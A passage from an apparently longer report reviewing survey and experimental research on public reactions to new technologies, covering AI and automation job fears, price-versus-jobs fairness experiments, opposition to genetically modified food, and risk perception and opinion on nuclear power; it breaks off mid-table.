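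The text reduced worry about national unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations. If worry followed a bell curve, the average reader would be less worried than about 56% of the control group. A follow-up of the American participants four weeks later found no sign that the worry had returned, so research evidence may have a longer effect than a politician's statement.

However, the text reduced worry about unemployment only among pessimists about technology, who still wanted as much government help for workers as before. Optimists wanted less help after reading it, and people in between wanted slightly more. The pessimists resemble the Latin Americans who accepted that trade lowers prices without becoming more favourable to it.

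This may be because about 90% of all respondents expected automation to affect some groups more than others, with low-skilled workers suffering most. A person can accept that the total number of jobs will stay the same and still expect a local cashier to lose their job. A second text, about robots reducing the share of work done by low-skilled people, had little effect, probably because most readers already believed it.

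### Seeing what AI can do

Watching AI do their own work could persuade people more than reading a statistic. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers a video of a language model performing their occupation's most frequent core task. The video affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as AI regulation or a tax on automation, but not support for ordinary redistribution.

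Anelli and colleagues' result conflicts with Golin and Rauh's, in which bad news about a worker's own job raised demand for redistribution. The results may differ because one experiment used a number and the other a demonstration, or because ChatGPT arrived between the two experiments. Other evidence is closer to Anelli and colleagues' result. Battiston and colleagues conclude that warnings about AI do not increase support for policies that protect workers, even among the workers AI could most easily replace, and they cite Haslberger and colleagues (2025) in support.

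Ordinary use of AI doesn't seem to reduce people's fears for their jobs. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski et al., 2026) reports that American workers see, on average, a 20% chance of losing their jobs to generative AI within two years, whether or not they use it at work. The Annenberg polls also found that heavy users and non-users were about equally pessimistic about jobs. These comparisons are not experiments, and the people who find AI most useful may also have the most exposed jobs. If so, the reassurance they get from using it could be offset by alarm about their exposure.

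### Beliefs about who wins and who loses

When people hear that AI will make the economy more productive, they have to guess who will benefit. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, including whether it would help workers or replace them. They then used a statistical method to group respondents by patterns in their answers.

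*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the method produced four groups. People most favourable to AI expect it to assist workers, and expect companies to pass on the gains through lower prices and better products. Those who see AI as a threat expect companies to replace workers to save money, and expect consumers to suffer as well.

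People who expect AI to take jobs therefore tend to doubt that they will gain even as shoppers, so a promise of cheaper goods may not reassure the people who most need persuading. They may agree that AI will cut a company's costs but expect the company's owners to keep the savings.

Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* divides respondents into "complementers", who expect AI to make workers more productive, and "substituters", who expect it to replace them. Complementers are more likely to favour retraining, education and social insurance, while substituters are more likely to favour robot taxes and limits on immigration. Retraining was still the most popular policy among supporters of every party.

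Politicians may misjudge voters' beliefs about AI's economic effects if they assume that voters share their own. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents and found systematic differences in how the two groups expected AI to affect firms, consumers and workers.

### Weighing a price cut against lost jobs

*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) reports a March 2022 survey of 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Participants were asked about a manufacturing firm that was introducing a new computer-based technology. They were told what would happen to prices, jobs and pay, so they did not have to guess. They rated how far they agreed that the firm's decision was fair, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly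 agree).

About two thirds of the participants took part in a conjoint experiment. Each saw four tables, and each table described a different outcome at the firm. For example, a table might contain this information:

| Feature | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of a car | $25,000 | $12,500 |
| High-skilled workers | 200 | 200 |
| Low-skilled workers | 200 | 50 |

The real tables also included the pay of both kinds of worker, and the product could be a car, a plane, a smartphone or a vaccine. A computer chose the values at random, so the next table might combine an unchanged price with much smaller job losses.

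About 5,400 people each rated four tables, for a total of more than 21,000 ratings. To estimate the effect of price, the researchers compared the average rating of all tables in which the price fell by half with the average for all tables in which it stayed the same, whatever else the tables contained. These averages are called marginal means. Large job losses were about equally common in both sets of tables, so they can't explain a difference between the averages.

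The marginal mean was 3.52 when the price fell by half and 3.19 when it did not change, a difference of 0.33 points. People were more sensitive to price than to any other feature. They also rated the decision fairer when the firm cut fewer low-skilled jobs or created more high-skilled ones.

Combining several features gives a sense of how much jobs mattered:

| Outcome at the firm | Average fairness (1–5) |
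| --- | --- |
| Price unchanged, 150 low-skilled jobs lost, no high-skilled jobs gained | 3.09 |
| Price halved, 50 low-skilled jobs lost, 150 high-skilled jobs gained | 3.60 |

These outcomes differ by 0.51 points. If the effects simply add up, price accounts for 0.33 points and the two job features for about 0.18. The firm started with 400 workers and ended with 250 in the first case and 500 in the second, so a difference of 250 jobs mattered about half as much to participants as halving the price.

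But halving the price of a car is an enormous benefit, and the result might be different if the largest price cut were 5%. The lost jobs also belonged to strangers at an imaginary firm, while anyone can imagine buying a cheaper car or phone. Magistro and colleagues similarly suggest that prices feel relevant to everybody, while job losses feel distant to people in other industries. Workers who expected to lose their own jobs might weigh lower prices against job losses very differently.

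Larger pay cuts made the firm's decision seem less fair, but larger pay rises did not make it seem fairer. This looks like loss aversion, but concern for the lower paid would produce the same pattern, even in people who weigh gains and losses equally, because the cuts fell on low-skilled workers who had earned $30,000 while the rises went to high-skilled workers who already earned $100,000.

Even the worst combination scored just above 3, the neutral point, and the best scored well below 4, which meant mild agreement. The benefits therefore changed judgements of fairness only modestly. A person can also think a firm acted fairly and still want the government to restrain it.

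Answers to the policy questions suggest that many people did keep those judgements separate. Magistro and colleagues asked about eight policies, including retraining, a basic income, job guarantees, trade restrictions and a tax on automation. Support for them did not clearly differ between the people who saw the tables and those who read only about the downsides of automation.

This helps reconcile the price result with the trade experiments, in which news of cheaper goods did not increase support for trade. Those experiments mostly measured policy views, which did not change in the automation experiment either. Learning about lower prices may improve people's opinion of a company without making them want a different law.

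### AI and offshoring compared

A later experiment used the same approach for both AI and trade. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* (2025), Magistro, Borwein and colleagues asked 6,000 Americans and Canadians to judge scenarios with different effects on prices and jobs. Some participants judged firms that adopted generative AI, and others judged firms that moved work abroad.

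In every scenario, price changes mattered at least as much as job changes. Offshoring is a form of trade, so this suggests people can care about how trade affects prices. It is therefore less likely that the American text on cheaper imports failed because people don't care about prices. It may have failed because it described a past gain to the whole country, while the scenarios let people compare specific prices.

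*Voters Favor AI Over Offshoring, But Partisan Divides Are Growing*, a short summary of the experiment, reports that the scenarios included price rises as well as cuts. Some of the sensitivity to price may therefore reflect dislike of paying more. If so, the sensitivity would be weaker evidence for the power of a promised benefit, since a company that promises abundance is offering lower prices, and people can already avoid the price rise by keeping the status quo.

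Participants preferred AI to offshoring overall, and the preference was especially strong among Democrats. A separate survey of 3,500 Americans, reported by McGill University (2026), found that job losses from offshoring were more likely than losses from automation to make people favour authoritarian leaders. People therefore care about how jobs disappear as well as how many are lost, and perhaps about who gets the work instead.

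This preference gives AI companies an advantage over promoters of trade, but people who prefer software to a foreign factory can still object to both.

### Vague promises and exact figures

The strong response to price cuts suggests that a specific benefit might persuade people where a general promise fails. The 2024 experiment partly tests this idea, because a third group read only a vague description of the gains and losses. It said that the firm's costs would fall, its prices "could also decrease", and some jobs would be gained and others lost.

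| What people read | Average fairness (1–5) |
| --- | --- |
| Costs only | 3.23 |
| Exact gains and losses, average of all tables | 3.37 |
| Vague gains and losses | 3.68 |

The vague description did better than the exact figures, so exactness alone does not make figures persuasive. The vague description even scored slightly higher than the best combination of price and jobs in the tables (3.60), although that difference could be due to chance.

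Magistro and colleagues suggest that people who read the vague text imagined better terms than the tables offered. In the average table, prices fell by about 21%, but the firm lost 33 jobs overall and cut the pay of its remaining low-skilled workers by a quarter. Someone told only that some jobs would be created and others lost could imagine a firm that grew and treated its staff well.

The introduction to the tables also said that assembly and factory workers would lose their jobs and that those who stayed would take a pay cut. The vague text didn't mention the pay cut or specify which workers would lose their jobs. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of exact numbers from the effect of learning who would suffer.

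The comparison with the costs-only text has a similar problem. That text quoted an employee of 20 years who called the change "devastating" and warned that up to 150 people would become unemployed. His distress may have lowered the text's score as much as the missing benefits did. Also, no group read only that the firm was adopting new technology, so it is unclear whether the vague text made the decision seem fairer or the other texts made it seem less fair.

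The evidence supports a narrower claim about price cuts. When people know in some detail what others will lose because of a technology, a large and definite price cut partly makes up for those losses in their judgement. A vague promise can do at least as well if the losses are also left vague.

AI companies are rarely in that position, because some of their leaders have given figures for the losses. Amodei's forecast that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs is much more specific than Altman's promise of "better stuff". No group in the 2024 experiment read about exact losses paired with vague gains. A useful follow-up would describe the same job losses to all participants, then promise some of them generally lower prices and others a specific price cut.

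It would also help to vary how certain the price cut is. A participant whose table listed a car at $12,500 could take that price as given, while a real customer has to wonder whether the firm will keep the savings for its shareholders. The people who most fear AI are also the ones who doubt that companies will pass the savings on. The tables therefore measure how much people value a guaranteed price cut, which may be much more than they value the promise of one.

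## Genetically modified food: surveys and market tests

Participants in the automation experiments rated hypothetical price cuts. With genetically modified food, researchers could put a labelled product on sale and see who bought it. They also have opinion surveys going back to the 1990s, which support two different explanations of why people object. One is that people see no benefit in the food, and the other is that many people think it morally wrong and would object regardless of the benefit.

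Genetic modification changes a plant's DNA directly, often by inserting a gene from another species. According to Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, promoters promised higher yields and lower pesticide bills for farmers, less pollution from farm chemicals, and new varieties to relieve hunger in poor countries. Developers also hoped to make food more nutritious. But *Signaling impacts of GMO labeling on fruit and vegetable demand* notes that the crops American farmers began planting in the mid-1990s mainly helped growers. Seed companies gained too, because they had a new product to sell.

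### Yes to medicine, no to food

In November 1999 the Eurobarometer, a regular survey of European public opinion, asked about seven uses of biotechnology, including medicines, crops and food. Gaskell and colleagues reported in *Biotechnology and the European public* (2000) that Europeans had become increasingly opposed to genetically modified food but still supported medical uses. This difference suggests that the opposition to food did not come from a general fear of tampering with genes.

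Respondents also said whether each use was useful, risky and morally acceptable. Usefulness and moral acceptability predicted support roughly twice as strongly as risk did. Modified food was called useful by 46% of Europeans and 69% of Americans. Gaskell and colleagues think this difference may help explain why Europeans were more hostile to it. In group discussions in ten European countries, people asked why anyone would alter food when the shops were full and the food was already good.

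To see how views of benefit and risk combine, Gaskell and colleagues sorted 4,524 respondents by whether they thought modified food would "bring benefits to many people" and whether they thought it posed a risk to future generations.

| Opinion of modified food | Share of respondents | Share of the group who would encourage it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit and risk | 18% | 52% |
| Benefit, no risk | 14% | 81% |
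| Risk, no benefit | 62% | 17% |
| Neither | 6% | 27% |

Among people who saw a risk, support was 35 points higher if they also saw a benefit. Among people who saw no benefit, support was only 10 points higher if they saw no risk either. Governments and companies had mostly responded to opposition by reassuring people about safety, but on these figures, reassurance alone would have won over few people in the largest group. Gaskell and colleagues compare modified food with mobile phones, which people bought despite warnings about brain damage because they found the phones useful.

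The 62% excludes people who gave a neutral answer or didn't know, so the share of all Europeans who saw only risk was smaller. The question about "many people" also measures belief in an overall benefit, while Gaskell and colleagues draw a conclusion about benefits to the consumer. Some people may see no benefit because they already find modified food repellent, and the survey can't distinguish them from people who looked for a benefit and found none.

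### Opposition whatever the benefits

In 2013, Scott, Inbar and Rozin asked Americans about genetically engineering plants and animals (*Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, 2016). Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 64% opposed it, and 71% of those opponents agreed that it "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". These absolute opponents made up 46% of the sample.

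The participants also read about people eating modified tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk, and rated their own disgust from 1 to 9. Absolute opponents averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. Scott and colleagues think that many people react to modified food as they would to a broken taboo, and that arguments about risks and benefits won't persuade them.

In the same survey, belief in the benefits did not help predict whether people wanted legal restrictions, once Scott and colleagues accounted for perceived risk, disgust and trust. This is consistent with the Eurobarometer result, despite the apparent conflict, because the Eurobarometer asked whether to encourage modified food. People who see no point in a technology have no reason to encourage it, but they can still lack a strong reason to ban it.

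The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein replied in *No Absolutism Here* (2016) that the survey contained no evidence of absolute opposition. In their reanalysis, perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in absolute opponents' moral judgements as disgust did. If people object because they expect harm, evidence of safety might persuade them. But Scott and colleagues had pointed out that disgust can make a food seem dangerous. Someone whose disgust led to worry would report both, so reanalysing the same answers can't settle which came first.

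Respondents also gave up nothing by agreeing with the statement about prohibition. When Scott and colleagues asked the same questions about fishing that kills dolphins, 72% took the absolute position. Few of them would probably let a village starve to save a dolphin, so some may have agreed only to express strong disapproval. Scott and colleagues accept that people often hold such values less firmly than they claim. They also accept that many opponents of modified food probably eat modified maize and soya in packaged food, perhaps without knowing it.

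A later survey of 1,599 people found the same answer even more common in Europe. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin) reports that 93% of French opponents and 87% of German ones said that the consequences did not matter. These results don't rule out the objection that the statement is too easy to agree with. But the team's 2019 conference slides, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, add that opposition responds specifically to arguments against the moral objection. If that is right, absolute opponents can change their minds, but a promise of benefits doesn't address their moral objection.

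### Golden Rice

Golden Rice offers a benefit that is hard to call trivial. Scientists modified it to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency is a major health problem in developing countries and can cause blindness. Yet opponents strongly resisted programmes to provide the rice to subsistence farmers in Africa and Asia. Scott and colleagues note that people oppose modified crops even when non-profit organisations develop them for the poor, so hostility to big companies can't be the whole explanation. Opponents might still suspect that non-profit crops would make it easier to introduce commercial ones.

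Scott and colleagues tested the humanitarian argument in a small pilot study with 355 online participants. Some rated ten arguments for modified food, including that it could prevent blindness and help end hunger, before answering the questions about absolute opposition. The others answered those questions first. Absolute opposition was 29% among people who had seen the arguments and 35% among those who had not. That difference could easily be due to chance, but with fewer than 200 people in each group, the pilot could have missed a real drop of 10 points. Participants overall found the benefits for the poor and the environment the most persuasive arguments, but absolute opponents rated even those below the midpoint of the scale.

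None of this evidence shows what the people who would eat the rice think. The pilot's respondents were Americans, who could judge the benefit only as help for other people. A mother whose child risks going blind might answer very differently.

### Information that made people buy less

Scholderer (2004), in *Consumer Attitudes towards Genetically Modified Foods in Europe*, describes an experiment that he and Lynn Frewer had published the year before. They showed 1,650 people in Denmark, Germany, Italy and Britain a modified beer or yoghurt. A control group saw only the product. The other groups also received one of the following:

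- a glossy brochure with balanced information about gene technology in food
- a sheet on the benefits of the product, which were environmental for the beer and medical for the yoghurt
- an advertisement that appealed to people's interest in new things
- an advertisement that appealed to their social values

None of the materials changed people's attitudes to modified food. But when participants chose between the modified product and three conventional brands, the materials made them less likely to choose the modified one. In the control group, 20% chose it, already fewer than the 25% expected by chance. In the other four groups, between 13% and 15% did.

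Scholderer and Frewer think the materials reminded people of attitudes they already had, making them more likely to act on those attitudes. Alfaro and colleagues explained their backfire effect on trade in a similar way, although their texts changed people's opinions, while the materials on genetically modified food changed only their choices. Sales talk can't be the whole problem, because the balanced brochure backfired about as much as the advertisements.

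Other attempts at persuasion did no better. In an experiment with 400 Germans, newspaper articles and television reports left attitudes unchanged overall, and the more favourable the item was, the more objections people thought of. In another, some of the 1,150 participants in Italy, Norway and Britain read about new ways to trace modified ingredients through the food chain. This did not affect how they saw the risks or benefits, or how much they trusted anyone. Scholderer reviewed six studies of this kind and found that communication had not changed attitudes in any of them.

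Tasting GM food may improve attitudes more than reading about it. In a 2004 Nordic experiment, enjoying cheese labeled as GM made people less negative about the technology.

### Whether trust comes first

Trust may affect whether people believe in the benefits. *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits* (Siegrist, 2000) tested a statistical model on 1,001 Swiss citizens. In the model, people who trust the institutions that use gene technology perceive more benefit and less risk, and those perceptions determine whether they accept it. For instance, a shopper who reads that a new potato needs less pesticide might count this as a benefit if she trusts the company and its regulator, while a shopper who doesn't might suspect that they are leaving something out.

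If Siegrist is right, doubt about the benefits comes partly from distrust of whoever promises them, so the two explanations overlap. The 62% who saw risk and no benefit may have included many people who had heard of the benefits but did not believe the companies or governments behind the claims. The Eurobarometer data fit this, since people with more trust in government, industry and shops were more likely to see a benefit and less likely to see a risk. Scott and colleagues found that trust had no separate effect on support for restrictions, but they held perceived risk constant, which excludes one of the ways trust affects support in Siegrist's model.

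Attitudes to modified food may also shape trust. *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003), by Frewer, Scholderer and Lone Bredahl, found that people's attitudes seemed to determine how far they trusted a source of information, and that trust did not change how they reacted to the information. If so, people who dislike modified food will distrust whoever praises it, and a more respected messenger won't help much. In Hiscox's work on trade, by contrast, an endorsement by economists raised support, perhaps because people defer to experts more readily on subjects they care less about. An experiment that changes the name on a leaflet also can't reproduce the trust a regulator earns or loses over twenty years.

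### What people bought at the roadside

John Knight and colleagues at a New Zealand university sold fruit from roadside stalls in New Zealand, Sweden, France, Belgium, Germany and Britain. They labelled some of it organic, some conventional, and some spray-free and genetically modified, and changed the prices after every 50 customers. All the fruit on a stall was the same, and none of it was modified. Customers learned this after choosing, just before they paid. If anyone asked, the staff said the modified plants made their own insecticide and so needed no spraying.

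Scitizen's *GM Food With Consumer Benefits Proves Popular Choice* (2007), Knight's own summary, reports the choices of 2,736 customers. At equal prices, organic fruit had the largest share in every country. Knight thought it more realistic for organic fruit to cost 15% more than the usual price and for modified fruit to cost 15% less, because its growers would save on spraying. At those prices, modified fruit had the largest share in New Zealand, Sweden and Germany, and at least 30% in Britain and France. These shares are estimates from a statistical model of the purchases.

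A modest discount thus made a real difference, as much larger price cuts did in the automation experiment. It is less clear how much being spray-free mattered, because all the modified fruit the team sold was spray-free. A Eurobarometer survey from the same period suggests that it mattered a good deal. In that survey, 51% of Europeans said they would definitely or probably buy modified food if it contained fewer pesticide residues, and only 36% if it were cheaper.

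Two British studies of 120 people each also suggest that the kind of benefit matters. In one, participants chose between cheeses that offered benefits such as better health, higher quality or kinder treatment of animals, and 79% gave more weight to the benefit than to the production method. In the other, participants chose between vegetable oils that differed only in brand, price and production method, and 67% decided almost entirely on the method. Scholderer warns that neither sample was large or representative enough to show how common these types of shopper are.

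The French results are hard to reconcile with absolute opposition. On Inbar and colleagues' slides, 85% of French respondents said they would prohibit genetic engineering whatever the benefits, yet modified fruit took at least 30% of sales at the French stall. The two studies are more than ten years apart, and the stall's customers were not a random sample of the French. Still, some people who say that benefits don't matter may well act as if they do. Knight's team also asked people in three of the countries to make the same choices on paper. Their answers differed so much from the real purchases that the team thought surveys may make shoppers look more hostile than they are. *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* found a similar inconsistency in the United States, among students who disliked modified food but didn't avoid it when they saw the label.

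A customer can want cheap cherries and still vote for a ban, though, so buying the fruit does not amount to consent. A product is also a success with 30% of the market, a share that would be too small to pass a proposal in a vote.

### Labels and the chance to refuse

Every customer at Knight's stalls could see which fruit was modified and choose something else. Being able to choose may itself make people more tolerant of modified food. *Beyond Risk Considerations* reports that Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk (2018) found that attitudes to modified food improved in Vermont after the state made labels compulsory. Companies have often opposed compulsory labels, arguing that they would look like a warning. The labels didn't make the food cheaper or healthier, so the usual promise of benefits can't explain the improvement. People may have felt more in control, or they may have noticed the label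 on familiar products that had never harmed them.

*Beyond Risk Considerations* adds that nobody has reported the same effect in Germany, which also requires labels. German producers can put the information in small print on the back of the packet, which may look more like concealment than openness. Scott and colleagues' survey found a hint of the same reaction. In three of their four stories, participants were more disgusted when the person in the story did not know that the food was modified. The researchers had not predicted this, but they suspect that participants thought the sellers had deceived the person.

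Gene-edited food comes from plants whose DNA scientists have altered at chosen points, and its labelling is still in dispute. In June 2026, a High Court judge ruled that ministers in England had received wrong advice about their powers to require labels and traceability for such food (Case, 2026, *Minister misled on gene editing labelling rules*).

### Europe's new rules

The European Union has meanwhile loosened its law on certain gene-edited plants. The European Commission reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted the new rules on 17 June 2026. They cover plants whose own genes breeders have altered at chosen points, and plants given genes from species they could cross with naturally. The rules entered into force in July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old rules on genetically modified organisms still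 cover these plants.

Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes two categories of plants. Those with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional plants once the authorities have checked them. Those with more extensive changes will still need a risk assessment and an authorisation. At Parliament's request, plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticide can't enter the first category, however small the change.

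The law thus judges a plant mainly by its final genetic make-up instead of by how breeders made it. That answers a worry about safety, but not the objection that the process itself is wrong. The intended benefits still go largely to growers. Jessica Polfjärd, who steered the law through Parliament, called it a "historic victory for Europe's farmers". Some plants that breeders are developing outside Europe, such as low-gluten wheat, would offer certain shoppers a benefit they can notice. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) reports that the law also bans these plants from organic production and protects farmers' right to save and replant seed.

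Opponents have challenged the law in court. *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, published in September 2026 by GMWatch, which campaigns against modified food, reports one case brought by the Slovak government and another by German organic plant breeders. The breeders belong to a coalition that includes food processors and traders, who earn part of their income by selling food without genetic modification. They know what they could lose, while the people who might one day eat low-gluten bread have not organised to defend the law.

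## Nuclear power: risk research and opinion surveys

Unlike shoppers, who can refuse to buy modified cherries, households can't choose which power station supplies their electricity, and people who live near a reactor can't easily avoid the risk. Their opposition prompted psychologists and engineers to study how much risk people will accept in return for a benefit. The public has also partly changed its mind about nuclear power.

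### Electricity too cheap to meter

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that the next generation would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage he predicted that famine would end, disease would decline and people would live far longer. These predictions overlap considerably with those Amodei made seventy years later.

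Some defenders of the industry say Strauss meant fusion, then a secret research programme, and not fission, the splitting of atoms that powers today's reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, Thomas Wellock, reports in the agency's *Too Cheap to Meter* that he found no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. When radio interviewers asked Strauss a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for reactors, he said it might be "close at hand". A year later he called fusion a very long-range prospect.

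Strauss stressed that he was speaking for himself, and the electricity industry distanced itself from him. One utility's president called the idea "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. If fuel makes up $15 of a $100 bill, for example, free fuel still leaves $85 to pay for power stations, cables and staff. The trade journal *Electrical World* wrote that utilities would welcome many more customers "with a meter in each and every one".

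Strauss's prediction of electricity "too cheap to meter" did not come true. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) lists high construction costs among the usual explanations for why so few new reactors open. The United States had 111 reactors in 1990 and 94 in 2025. Strauss's phrase long outlasted the industry's attempts to disown it. In 2003 the chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, complained that it had "plagued" nuclear power since the early days.

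### Voluntary and involuntary risk

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much risk a society will accept for a given benefit. He used accident records and economic data instead of asking people, because he assumed that society had already reached a roughly optimal balance by trial and error. Researchers call this the revealed preference method.

Starr concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards that bring the same benefit. He also concluded that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify eight times the risk. If that rule were right, a promise of abundance should be extremely persuasive, because a tenfold increase in benefit would justify a thousandfold increase in risk, enough to make up for the risk being involuntary.

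In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) showed how little data supported these rules. Part of the evidence for the cube rule was that miners' accident rates rose with roughly the cube of their hourly wage. But mining companies pay miners mainly for their work and only partly for the danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the work itself, risk rose in almost direct proportion to the remaining pay.

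They also refitted Starr's data on other activities. In the best fit for voluntary risks, risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8. For involuntary risks, the power was about six, but that curve was fitted to just three data points after they dropped natural hazards, which have no benefit. The two curves crossed, so no single number such as 1,000 could describe the gap between them.

The benefit figures were just as sensitive to assumptions. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American by estimating how much smaller the economy would be without it. Otway and Cohen showed that counting the utilities' output instead gives only about $100.

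They still thought that choice and personal control affect which risks people accept. But accident records show only which risks people ran, not what they believed about those risks or what alternatives they had. A commuter who drives because there is no bus counts the same in these records as one who prefers to drive. Starr therefore measured which risks people put up with and treated that as consent.

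### Dread

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people from the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic group, to judge 30 activities and technologies. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study online with 75 Americans.

Participants first rated either the benefit of each item to society or its risk of causing death. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a 20 meant twice the benefit or risk. They then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the item would have to be. Finally, they rated nine characteristics of each risk on scales from 1 to 7.

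Nuclear power and X-rays make a useful comparison because both can expose people to radiation. These are the averages from the repeated study:

| Judgement | Nuclear power | X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit to society | 58 | 44 |
| Current risk | 64 | 20 |
| Acceptable risk | 25.5 | 24.1 |
| Involuntary (1–7) | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Kills many people at once (1–7) | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Dreaded (1–7) | 5.3 | 2.5 |
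| Unknown to science (1–7) | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Participants would accept about the same risk from nuclear power and X-rays, and they thought nuclear power brought more benefit. But they wanted nuclear power to be about 2.5 times safer, while they thought X-rays could be slightly riskier than they are. They also believed science understood the two risks about equally well. The big differences were in dread and in the prospect of many deaths at once.

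The nine scales overlap a good deal. In the repeated study, for instance, people also saw voluntary risks as controllable, which makes it hard to tell whether Starr was right to single out choice. Statistically, the scales reduce to two main dimensions. Dread covers risks that seem catastrophic, fatal and beyond control, and unfamiliarity covers risks that seem new, delayed or poorly understood. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that dread matters more. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

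Experts seemed to judge risk by the number of deaths in an average year. *Rating the Risks*, an early account of this research, shows how much their view of risk could therefore differ from the public's. When participants imagined a disastrous year, almost 40% expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people, and more than 25% expected at least 100,000 deaths. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment from the period, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and put the odds against it happening in the following year at two million to one.

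On those figures, such an accident adds less than 0.002 deaths to the yearly average, so an expert who counts average deaths can almost ignore it, but someone who wants to know how bad things could get won't. The comparison also slightly favors the experts, because "prompt" deaths exclude later cancers.

The effect of perceived benefit is less clear. In 1978, people accepted somewhat more risk from items they considered more beneficial, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.42 in the two groups. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such link. Their participants rated handguns the riskiest item on the list and not very beneficial, yet considered the current risk about acceptable. These correlations compare average ratings of 30 very different things, so they can't show whether someone would accept a reactor more readily if it halved her electricity bill.

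Critics also objected to what the questionnaires left out. According to Slovic and colleagues, Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1982 that such studies ignore the social processes that determine which dangers a society fears. That year, Otway and Thomas argued that disputes about risk are really about whether the institutions making the decisions are legitimate and who gets the hazards and the benefits. None of the nine original scales covers either subject. A participant who distrusted the Atomic Energy Commission could express that only indirectly, perhaps by rating the risk as involuntary or dreadful. In Siegrist's Swiss research on gene technology, trust shaped how much risk people saw.

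The choice of scales may have influenced the results too. When Hutchinson asked people in 1980 how similar various hazards were, they placed nuclear power quite close to ordinary electricity.

### What accidents did to opinion

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania caused no immediate deaths, and experts expected few if any later cancers, but it did great damage to the American nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people treat an accident as a sign of future trouble, so a small failure in a technology they don't understand can alarm them more than a deadlier accident in a familiar one.

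But the League's members had ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items before Three Mile Island, so the accident did not create the fear. Accidents also did not always leave a majority opposed. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* reports that 57% of Americans favoured nuclear energy and 37% opposed it in 1994, eight years after the much worse disaster at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Gallup first asked the question that year, so its figures can't show how far either accident had moved opinion.

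American supporters of nuclear energy outnumbered opponents from 2004 to 2015, even after the March 2011 disaster that destroyed three reactor blocks at Fukushima in Japan. Gallup has recorded a majority opposed only once, in 2016, and links that result to low fuel prices.

The Swiss Federal Office of Energy's *Attitudes towards radioactive waste in Switzerland* (2008 and 2013) reports surveys from before and after Fukushima. In the 2008 survey, 40% of respondents favoured nuclear energy, 52% opposed it and 8% didn't know. In 2013, the figures were 41%, 57% and 2%. Opposition grew mainly because fewer people were undecided. The second survey took place two years after the disaster, so it would have missed a sharp drop in support that had already reversed. By then the government had also decided to phase out nuclear power.

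Many Swiss opponents of nuclear power accepted that it has a climate benefit. In 2013, 67% of respondents agreed that nuclear power has the advantage of emitting less greenhouse gas than coal or oil, a slightly higher share than in 2008. Only 43% were in favour of it or undecided, so at least 24% must have accepted the climate benefit and still opposed the technology.

### Reluctant acceptance

Some people who accept nuclear power's climate benefit support it, but without enthusiasm. In Britain, Nick Pidgeon and colleagues (2008) found that when people considered nuclear power as a way to limit climate change, their support was weak and conditional, which became known as reluctant acceptance. A reluctant accepter might prefer wind farms but still choose a reactor over a hotter climate, and could withdraw that support if wind farms turned out to be enough.

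The Swiss surveys show how weak support can be. In 2008, 33% were "fairly in favour" of nuclear energy and only 7% "totally in favour". The surveys also asked opponents whether they would change their minds if there were a safe and permanent solution for radioactive waste. In 2008, 37% said they would, but by 2013 this had fallen to 28%. Even 28% of opponents changing their minds would have turned the 57% majority against nuclear power into a 57% majority for it. But the Office warns that people are not always good at predicting their own opinions, and 82% of respondents thought there was no safe way to dispose of highly radioactive waste.

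Control over the decision also seems to have mattered. In 2008, 52% of opponents who would leave decisions about a nearby waste site to the authorities said they would change their minds if the waste problem were solved, compared with 36% of those who wanted to take part in the decision themselves. Governments that need a site have also offered communities money, with mixed results.

### The recovery of the 2020s

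American support has since grown on several measures. Pew asked the first question below and Gallup the other three.

| Question | Earlier result | Latest result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favour more nuclear power plants | 43% (2020) | 59% (2025) |
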